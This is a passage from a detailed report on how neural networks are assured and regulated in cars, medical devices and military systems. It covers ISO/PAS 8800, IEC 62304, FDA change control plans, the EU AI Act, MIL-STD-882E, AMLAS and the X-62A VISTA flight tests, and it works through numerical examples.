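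The developers retrain a network from a self-driving truck. They train many candidates, keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test images, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false reports. They record their reasons in a development log.

### Verification, validation and the argument

People who took no part in development assemble the verification images. They add extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in poor light. Hawkins reports that the chosen model's mAP stays at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale.

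The stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze result alone can't show this, because the example includes no human score and no conversion of 0.5 into metres of visibility. If the model fell short in dense fog, the developers would have to report the limitation to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team might add another sensor or forbid self-driving beyond a certain level of fog.

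Verification checks the component against its AI safety requirements. Validation checks that SR1 to SR3 hold once the component is in the complete system, with the real camera behind a real windscreen. The BSI example describes validation but doesn't carry it out.

The assurance argument connects this evidence to the claim that the network is safe enough for its use. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software supplier's summary of the specification, places the argument at the start of the life cycle, so that developers know what evidence they need before they collect it. It also describes monitoring in service, which the BSI example omits. The manufacturer collects data from cars on the road, analyses incidents and periodically re-examines the argument. If a country introduces a new style of stop sign, the old tests no longer represent the roads the cars drive on,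 and the network may need retraining.

Few companies seem to follow ISO/PAS 8800 routinely. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed industry professionals and researchers and found that some individuals knew the specification, but their organisations largely lacked formal frameworks for following it. The study is small, with 12 interviews in its first round, but it dates from June 2026, a year and a half after ISO/PAS 8800 was published.

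### What does an ASIL mean for a network?

For ordinary code, ISO 26262 has tables that recommend methods for each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). MC/DC, for example, is highly recommended only at ASIL D. ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for not defining how an AI system should achieve an ASIL. A developer can't look up whether an mAP of 0.90 and a haze test are enough for ASIL B, or what more ASIL D would require.

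A general table of accuracy thresholds would be arbitrary, because the acceptable number of missed stop signs depends on the road, the speed and the rest of the vehicle. A table of methods would be easier to defend, and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, has made its own. CARIAD adds three phases to the life cycle (preparing data, training and deployment) and defines properties such as robustness for the output of each. It then rates test methods by how effectively they establish those properties, following the idea of "rigour" in IEC 61508, and assigns a higher ASIL to more effective methods. Volkswagen teams already use the scheme, and one developer says it exposed gaps in the choice of training data. CARIAD offers no evidence that networks tested in this way fail less often, so an outside assessor would have to judge whether the ratings are sound.

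Developers can also reduce what they need to show for the network by splitting a safety requirement between independent elements. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition and permits these splits:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If detecting pedestrians is an ASIL B requirement, a conventional radar function could be assigned ASIL B and the camera's neural network QM (ordinary quality management). Engineers write these levels as B(B) and QM(B). They keep the original level in brackets because it still determines some obligations, such as the targets for random hardware failures.

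Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself. If the radar can't do this because it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a parked van beside her, the network is still safety-critical despite its QM label. The elements must also be independent, so that no shared power supply, processor or design error can make both fail. Two networks trained on the same images aren't independent, since the umbrella is missing from the training data for both.

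If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If the radar misses a fifth of the people whom the camera misses, both miss the same person once in 500 cases. ISO 26262 requires developers to analyse dependent failures caused by faults, but a weakness that the sensors share when they are working as designed falls under ISO 21448. A decomposition that satisfies ISO 26262 therefore doesn't by itself show that ISO 21448 is satisfied. Conventional code that checks a network's output can also form part of a decomposition, if it meets the same conditions.

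### Many functions on one computer

Avionics computers often host several programs, usually in partitions with fixed memory and time slots. Cars increasingly use powerful central computers on which the mix of programs changes after sale. AUTOSAR, a consortium of car makers and suppliers, designed its Adaptive Platform for these computers as a standard layer of services between the operating system and the programs.

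AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2020) cites machine learning and the processing of images and radar data as reasons to support high-performance processors and accelerators. The platform is also meant to allow software upgrades in the field, and to run applications rated from QM to ASIL D within one partition while maintaining freedom from interference. This means that a fault in a lower-rated program can't overwrite a higher-rated one's memory, use up its processor time or corrupt its messages, so an error in a parking display, for example, can't delay the pedestrian detector.

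AUTOSAR gives the platform no ASIL rating because it publishes an architecture, and the safety of a finished product depends on the hardware and how people build it. It warns that developers can still build an unsafe system even if they use the platform's safety mechanisms.

The operating system has to provide much of the separation. Independent assessors have certified some commercial operating systems, such as QNX OS for Safety, up to ASIL D. Such a certificate covers functions like scheduling and memory protection under the conditions in the product's safety manual. It doesn't cover the network, the inference engine or the accelerator's driver, which need their own evidence. Sharing an engine between applications is more attractive in a car than in a cruise adviser, which is why the Eclipse S-CORE project proposed shared versions of selected libraries.

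### Replacing the model over the air

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car. An authority confirms that the type of vehicle complies with the relevant regulations, many of which come from the United Nations. A later software update could undo that compliance, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021, is designed to prevent this. itemis' *UNECE R156* points out that the regulation applies to updates by cable in a workshop as well as to those over the air.

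The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of controlled procedures and not a piece of software. According to Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis, this system must record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect and whether it involves any type-approval requirement. An identifier called an RXSWIN links the approved function to its software. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, where the identifier combines the number of the steering regulation, 79, with the manufacturer's version number. If an update fails or is interrupted, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

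Suppose the manufacturer retrains the pedestrian detector with umbrellas in the data. Replacing the model would involve roughly these steps:

1. Engineers trace the new images to the requirement that the old model failed, and check that the test images include umbrellas that the model never saw in training.
2. They repeat the earlier tests as well as the new ones and compare results condition by condition. An average can improve because the model now finds umbrellas, even if it has become worse at finding children.
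3. They check the converted model on every version of the car computer that will receive it, including its running time and its effect on other programs.
4. They update the assurance argument and assess whether the change affects the approval for emergency braking, which for cars comes under UN Regulation 152. If it does, the manufacturer has to ask the authority to extend the approval.
5. The cars check that the update is authentic and complete, install it when it is safe to do so, and keep a way back to the old model.

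Regulation 156 applies mainly to the last two steps and sets no accuracy requirement for a model. A manufacturer could comply with it and still send a worse detector to a million cars in a week. Owners may postpone an update, so several versions of the model can be in use at once, and the manufacturer needs valid evidence for each.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. Its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), passed its last review in 2024. The draft third edition of Part 8, on supporting processes, went to a ballot that opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication no earlier than 2027, with updates for AI. The Chinese edition of that post forecast guidance on training data and changes to make the software part fit machine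 learning better. The draft Part 8 exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, so the 2018 edition will remain relevant for years.

ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full international standards. On 7 October 2026 the committee registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements and the life cycle. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects have only just begun, so developers will not soon learn from them what suffices at each ASIL. Work on a separate report that applies the current specification to automotive examples began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

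On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements and that a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. Countries in the older, 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer agreement and have to put the rules into their own law.

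Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft rules as based on a safety case, another name for an assurance case, rather than a single performance metric. The rules don't set a pass mark for a perception network. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, monitoring in service and data recording, and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. An argument made under ISO/PAS 8800 could form the part of the safety case that covers the model. It is less certain how authorities will judge such arguments, because the guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) listed it for discussion in September.

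## What must be shown for a model in a medical device?

IEC 62304, the software standard for medical devices, has no equivalent of MC/DC. Manufacturers choose their own verification methods and acceptance criteria, so a neural network conflicts with fewer rules in IEC 62304 than in DO-178C. But IEC 62304 doesn't cover validation of the device, so evidence that a model works for patients has to come from risk management, performance tests and sometimes a clinical study.

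Published evidence of this kind exists for Caption Guidance, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in February 2020. Its neural networks run on a portable heart ultrasound machine and assess the image as it forms. The software shows the operator how to move the probe and saves a clip when the view is good enough. In a study that Narang, Bae and colleagues published in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2021, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

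The study tested nurse, software and machine together, which is how the device is used. A wrong hint from a network counted only if the final picture was unusable. The study compared the nurses with trained sonographers but not with nurses working without the software, so it can't show how much the networks contributed to the result.

### Software of unknown provenance

Few manufacturers write all of their software. IEC 62304 defines software of unknown provenance (SOUP) as either generally available software that was not developed for the medical device or earlier software without adequate development records.

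Suppose a company makes a wearable heart monitor that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The monitor runs its network with LiteRT for Microcontrollers, the open-source engine from the Zephyr demonstration. The company developed that network from one that a university had trained on public heart recordings. A missed detection could leave a patient untreated, so the company assigns the software to class C. The table applies the SOUP rules to the engine and the university's network, using invented figures.

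| What IEC 62304 requires | Inference engine | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the item (all classes) | Name, supplier and exact version | Name, source and a checksum of the weights file |
| Specify what it must do and how well (B, C) | Run the network's six operators within 50 milliseconds, in a fixed block of memory | Turn ten seconds of a single-lead recording into features that support 94% detection |
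| Specify the hardware and software it needs (B, C) | Processor, compiler and memory | Sampling rate, filters, electrode position and number format |
| If its failure could contribute to a hazard, evaluate at least the supplier's published list of defects for that version (B, C) | Open and fixed defects, checked against the six operators | Usually no such list; the nearest substitutes are stated limitations, corrections to the training data and papers that report failures |

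The company must also control the risks. If the engine has a known rounding defect in one operator, engineers can avoid that operator, patch the code or show that the error is too small to matter. They can store a few recordings with known answers in the monitor and run them at start-up, which would expose a corrupted engine or weights file. To control the risks from the model itself, they can reject noisy recordings and test the finished detector on patients from other hospitals. The maintenance plan must state how the company will handle upgrades, fixes and the end of the supplier's support.

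These rules are fairly easy to apply to the engine. They are much more lenient than DO-178C, under which an engine without requirements or development records is hard to use. A medical manufacturer may use such an engine even in class C, provided it specifies what it needs from the engine and deals with the risks.

The pretrained model fits the SOUP category less well, but it arguably counts because the standard's definition of a software item includes control data, and weights determine what the program computes. Retraining by the company's own engineers is a weak argument for no longer treating the model as SOUP if nobody knows what data the university used, since the earlier training still influences the result.

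Missing records can also spoil the company's tests. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients in its test set were also in the university's training data. If the detector is right for 99% of those patients and 90% of the others, it scores 93.6% overall. It would then appear to meet a requirement of 93%, although it achieves only 90% on patients who weren't in the training data. The overlap wouldn't show up in a defect list, so the company should obtain the list of training patients or collect new test recordings.

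### The second edition of IEC 62304

The edition now in use dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015. Published dates for its successor differ by about three years. In one version of a blog post, the software supplier Critical Software gave the date as 12 August 2026. In a later version, it said that the final-draft stage began on 22 May 2026 and that it expected publication in late 2026 or 2027.

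Reports from closer to the drafting committee contradict this. According to the Johner Institute, the working group received just under 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was about to issue a second in early July 2026. The institute doesn't expect a final draft until 2028, and the IEC forecasts publication in October 2028. *IEC 62304 ED2*, a project page from the Serbian standards body ISS, also places the work at the committee-draft stage. The 2026 and 2027 dates are therefore almost certainly wrong, and a company that follows Critical Software's advice to plan against a settled text would be relying on one that can still change.

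The draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels of process rigour. Level I corresponds roughly to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. According to slides by Christian Kaestner, who is on the drafting team, and Lola Furlong (*What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*), a manufacturer can claim Level I if the software is very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible.

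The draft also changes how manufacturers treat probability. They must still assume that the software contains defects, but may argue that those defects seldom cause failures. The slides use the formula

$$P_0 = P_1 \times P_2,$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that a defect shows itself as a failure. In medical risk management, $P_2$ is usually the probability that the resulting situation leads to harm, and $P_0$ is the overall probability of harm. If a manufacturer can't quantify $P_1$, it must assume the highest level.

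$P_1$ is hard to estimate for ordinary code. A classifier's error rate is easier to measure, but the result may not help the manufacturer. If the heart monitor misses 5% of patients with atrial fibrillation, the manufacturer could not call a failure very unlikely and would need another reason to claim Level I.

Some requirements increase at both levels, where manufacturers would have to plan the architecture, record their verification methods and state how independent the verifiers were. Level II also adds static code review. However, the Johner Institute reports a discussion about letting manufacturers bring back something like classes B and C within Level II, which would leave their existing processes largely unchanged.

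Critical Software expects an explicit AI life cycle covering data, training and monitoring, and NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) also describes an AI development life cycle with its own phases. Kaestner and Furlong describe a smaller addition, with requirements to plan any AI work and an annex of guidance, while other standards cover data and algorithms. Jama Software's recap of a later webinar with Kaestner describes AI's small role as deliberate. By July 2026 even the planning requirements may have shrunk, because IntuitionLabs describes a working draft whose AI annex adds nothing mandatory.

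A more general clause could matter as much for models. Kaestner explains in the webinar that it requires manufacturers to control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as the compiler and test tools. For a trained model, that could mean the dataset, the training code and its settings, and the weights, since retraining may not reproduce them.

### Risks that come from learning

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971. They identify hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, reduce the risks and monitor the product after sale. In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying this process to machine learning. ISO (2026) describes it as guidance for use with ISO 14971, so it adds no separate process.

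NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) finds its table of hazards the most useful part. The 15 rows cover problems such as poor data, overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and overtrust, and each one runs from hazard to harm to possible controls. Two rows for the heart monitor might look like this:

| Hazard | Sequence of events | Hazardous situation | Harm | Possible control |
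|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data came only from patients lying still | A patient walks, and movement distorts the signal | The monitor misses atrial fibrillation | A preventable stroke | Add recordings from walking patients; report "no reading" when the signal is poor |
| Overtrust | A doctor treats a clear result as proof of a normal rhythm | The patient has no further tests | Delayed treatment | State the miss rate with the result; advise more tests if symptoms continue |

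The specification also has a six-level autonomy scale, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. It treats retraining and continuous learning as separate options with different risks. According to NSF, the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining, when to return to an older version and how often to check for drift, which is a gradual change in the inputs or the model's performance. The plan should also track versions of the device, model, training data and test data. For instance, a new type of electrode could alter the signal enough to make the old test results unreliable.

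NSF's main complaint is that the specification lists the problems but not how to measure them. It mentions sample sizes, label reliability and drift thresholds, but doesn't elaborate on any of them. A manufacturer could fill in every row of the table and still have no basis for deciding whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable.

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The reason is probably that the guidance, as NSF observes, assumes models with a limited range of outputs and a known right answer. That suits a rhythm detector but not a program that writes free text. The boundary is unclear, because some programs that remove noise from scans are generative networks, and a language model can serve as a classifier with three permitted answers. NSF expects manufacturers of such devices to decide for themselves whether the guidance applies and to justify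 the decision in the risk file. The FDA has no settled position on generative AI either. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to get comments on how to assess these devices before and after sale.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Retraining creates a regulatory problem, because a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. Manufacturers can avoid this for some changes by describing them in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original submission, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers the three main US routes to market: 510(k), which compares a device with one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk;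 and premarket approval, for high-risk devices. Caption Guidance was an early device with such a plan, which the FDA singled out in a 2021 document on AI in medical devices.

A plan has three parts. For the heart monitor they might contain the following:

- The description of modifications limits the changes to new weights for the existing network, trained on more recordings from adults to reduce false alarms. The intended use, electrodes and inference engine stay the same.
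- The modification protocol specifies how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release. A new model must detect at least 94% of patients with atrial fibrillation, raise fewer false alarms than the old one, and do no worse in any listed age group.
- The impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. Fewer false alarms would spare people needless tests, but the model might become less sensitive, and the minimum of 94% is there to control that risk.

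Suppose the authorised model detects 95% of patients with atrial fibrillation and gives a false alarm for 3% of other people. The company retrains it and measures 95% and 2% on a test set large enough to support the comparison. Among 10,000 users, of whom 200 have the condition, false alarms would fall from 294 to 196, and missed patients would stay at 10. If the results in each age group are also acceptable, the company can release the new weights under the plan. It still has to update its records and tell users what changed. How much of the software evidence it must repeat depends on how the weights are packaged.

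A second attempt might detect only 93% of patients, with the same 2% false-alarm rate. Overall accuracy would still rise, from about 97.0% to 97.9%, because most users are healthy. But the monitor would miss 14 patients instead of 10, so the protocol would block the release.

Suppose the company wants to offer the monitor for children, whose hearts beat faster. The plan covers only adults, so this change is outside it, however well the new model performs. Adding a patient group changes the intended use, so the company would have to make a new submission with evidence from children.

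A security fix to the inference engine would also be outside this plan, which covers only new weights. The company would decide whether the fix needs a new submission under the FDA's ordinary rules for software changes, which require one for a 510(k) device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

A plan is only as good as its tests, and repeated retraining can wear them out. If a model that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is

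$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Reusing one test set makes the results less independent because developers can tune their models to it. A sensible protocol would limit the number of attempts or require test data from new patients.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is less settled. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published in January 2025, recommends what to include in a marketing submission and how to manage a device throughout its life. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that it moved to the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It was therefore still a draft almost two years after publication, but manufacturers can use it as a sign of what reviewers will ask for.

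### How the EU's AI Act reaches devices, aircraft and cars

The European Union also regulates medical AI through its general AI law, the AI Act. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to them directly, alongside the product law. Civil aviation and road vehicles are in Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to these products, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under each sector's own laws. EASA's proposed rules on AI assurance are an example of this process.

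The Act classes a network in a medical device as high-risk if the network is a safety component or the device itself, and if the product law requires an independent body to assess the product. The heart monitor would probably qualify, because a failure of its detector could endanger a patient's health. Its manufacturer would then have to meet the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping, as well as the medical device rules.

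The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, amended the Act and postponed these obligations. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the Act |
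| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices |

The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law, but most requirements don't have such a standard yet.

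If a company puts the first unit of a heart monitor on the market before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining counts as such a change. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment, which resembles the FDA's plans. That wording less clearly covers a frozen model whose weights are occasionally updated.

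The direct route may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December to simplify the medical device rules, would also move medical devices to Section B. AI requirements would then reach them through their own sector's law, as with aircraft and cars. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the simplification in December. Until a change becomes law, a manufacturer planning a device for 2028 has to prepare for both the AI Act and the medical device rules.

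## What must be shown for a model in a military system?

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and civil aviation authorities normally do not regulate fighter aircraft. A defence ministry buys and operates its equipment, and usually certifies it too. The US Air Force assesses its aircraft against a military airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, though programmes often apply DO-178C to the software. The US services run their own safety reviews of weapons under Department of Defense Instruction (DoDI) 5000.69.

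A ministry can also knowingly accept a risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense rates each hazard as High, Serious, Medium or Low by severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone is High if it is likely to occur at some point in an item's life, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium if it is so unlikely that nobody expects it. The design can eliminate such a hazard, but otherwise its rating never falls below Medium. An official must formally accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to the hazard. Under US policy, the programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition accepts High ones. A representative of the users must also agree to Serious and High risks. The maker of an airliner can't get a weak safety case approved by having a senior official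 accept the risk.

### Severity and control

MIL-STD-882E treats software separately because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Its software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding level, instead combines the severity of the worst mishap with the software's control over the hardware.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
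|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard; or displays information that demands immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
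| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is a list of tasks. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth testing and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

Suppose an army buys a neural network that detects people in front of a supply truck. The worst mishap is that the truck runs someone over, so the severity is Catastrophic however the army uses the network. If a driver watches the road through the windscreen while the network outlines people on a screen, the driver can still see anyone the network misses. The network is then in category 4 and has index 3. If the truck has no driver and the network alone decides when to brake, it is in category 1 and has index 1.

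A network described as an adviser can still have index 1. If the driver sits behind armour and sees only the screen, they have to brake as soon as an outline appears. This puts the network in category 2 with index 1, the same index as in the driverless truck. Adding an independent radar that can stop the driverless truck in time also puts its network in category 2, but the index stays at 1.

Even the first classification is debatable. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard's definitions limit to Marginal and Negligible mishaps, yet the matrix has a Catastrophic entry for category 4. A strict assessor might insist on category 3 and index 2.

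Index 1 requires analyses of design and code that index 3 does not, and these are the least informative analyses for a neural network. Unlike the civil standards, MIL-STD-882E provides an alternative to completing them. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme records the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. If the tasks for index 3 are incomplete, the programme records the contribution as Medium.

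An army can therefore field a network that nobody can analyse in the prescribed way, provided an official signs to take responsibility for it. That official still needs test results to know what they are accepting, because a "High" rating in this case means only that evidence is missing and does not measure how often the network overlooks a person. Outsiders can read the standard but seldom the results of applying it, because the hazard records are for the contractor and the government.

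### US guidance on AI

MIL-STD-882E has no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force drafted a revision F in January 2021, and its cover letter, quoted in Green (2023), *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft was to add a criticality index for AI, but the index was unfinished. The letter objected that hazard analysis assumes deterministic software. That objection is weak for a frozen network, and the lack of any substitute for design and code analysis is a stronger one.

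A month after that draft, the Pentagon decided to set up a working group on the standard's future. By October 2024 a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). The group could still recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting one from industry. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the edition of 27 September 2023 as current. Change 1 requires engineers to also consider harm to civilians in military operations, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024). A safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still cites MIL-STD-882E.

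Engineers have also proposed their own additions. Green describes guidelines by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, that include 14 level-of-rigour tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) sorts AI by level of authority, from assisting a person to making decisions that nobody can override. Its presenters expected requests to release systems at every level except the last.

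Official guidance on testing has moved faster. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. Its companion, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), states that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often untestable or poorly defined, and that black-box components have unknown performance in untested scenarios. It also states that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. For the driverless truck, they have to deal in advance with every situation that a driver would have handled while driving.

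### The British safety case and AMLAS

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on argument. Under Def Stan 00-56, its safety management standard, the contractor supplies a safety case, or assurance case, for the system's stated use and environment. Under British practice, risks to life should also be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Senior officers called duty holders are accountable for the remaining risk.

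A contractor with a neural network can therefore choose its own methods, but must justify them. It doesn't have to begin with a fixed list of code analyses that suit neural networks poorly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds rules for AI. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) summarises its five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also covers governance, quality, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

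Part 1 of JSP 936 is public. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, June 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying Part 1. Pulse Augur summarises the paper as a sign that assurance methods need further development.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, shows how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Anyone can read it, and it isn't specific to defence. It has six stages, and at each one developers fill in a template argument and attach their evidence. For the driverless truck they might proceed as follows:

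1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the truck, its surroundings and the network's role, then assign the network a safety requirement from the system's hazard analysis. Here it must detect people early enough for the truck to stop.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as detecting anyone within 40 metres in at least nine of any ten consecutive frames. A robustness requirement extends this to dust, smoke, darkness and camouflage clothing. Experts check that the numbers really follow from the braking distance.
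3. **Data.** The team specifies what makes the images relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, the same qualities that the stop-sign example required. It collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and justifies any shortfall.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models and record why they chose one, as in the stop-sign example.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model on images that the developers have never seen, and may add formal proofs. If the network misses kneeling soldiers, the team returns to the data stage.
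6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the truck, test the two together and plan how the truck will cope with bad inputs and wrong outputs.

The finished argument restores some traceability, as under ISO/PAS 8800, but AMLAS doesn't specify how many images of camouflaged people are enough or whether nine frames in ten is a sensible target. It also takes the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle as given, so any error in that analysis carries over into the network's requirements. And it was written mainly for supervised learning, whereas the best-known military flights of learned controllers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

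### An F-16 flown by learned controllers

In early December 2022, developers loaded AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, and flew it several times over a few days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agents had gone from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency.)

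The aircraft suited the job because the Air Force had long used it to imitate other aircraft. A simulation system can fly it while a safety pilot stands ready to take over with the ordinary F-16 controls. I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* lists SACS among the parts of the upgraded system. SACS hosts the autonomy software on its own mission computer. The agents therefore worked in an added layer, and the aircraft could fly without them. A safety trip disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds set limits. This is a simple form of run-time assurance, in which trusted code supervises code that is not fully trusted.

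Within a year the agents were dogfighting against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Edwards Air Force Base reports that in these attacks the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. A safety pilot has very little time to notice and correct a mistake at that range, so the protection also depended on automatic limits and the gradual build-up.

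The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of roughly 4,800 per flight. Under ordinary certification, each change would need an impact analysis and have to be verified again before the next flight. According to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the safety trip allowed the team to update agents and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. The approval evidently depended more on the aircraft, its limits and its pilots than on a full examination of each new agent.

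That result is useful for flight testing, but it gives much less support to an agent on an uncrewed aircraft, where a safety trip has no pilot to hand control to. Edwards Air Force Base says the flights proved that "non-deterministic" AI can be used safely in aerospace, but 21 flights are too few to establish a low accident rate. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 13% per flight ($1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13$). The published accounts don't report the number of safety trips or the agents' failure rates, which would be more informative than the absence of accidents.

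Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes new equipment that will let researchers test agents with several operational sensors, including an infrared search-and-track pod that the X-62 already carries. Running perception networks in flight will make approval harder, because the agents will depend on data that can be wrong or that an opponent can manipulate.

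### What US policy requires for autonomous weapons

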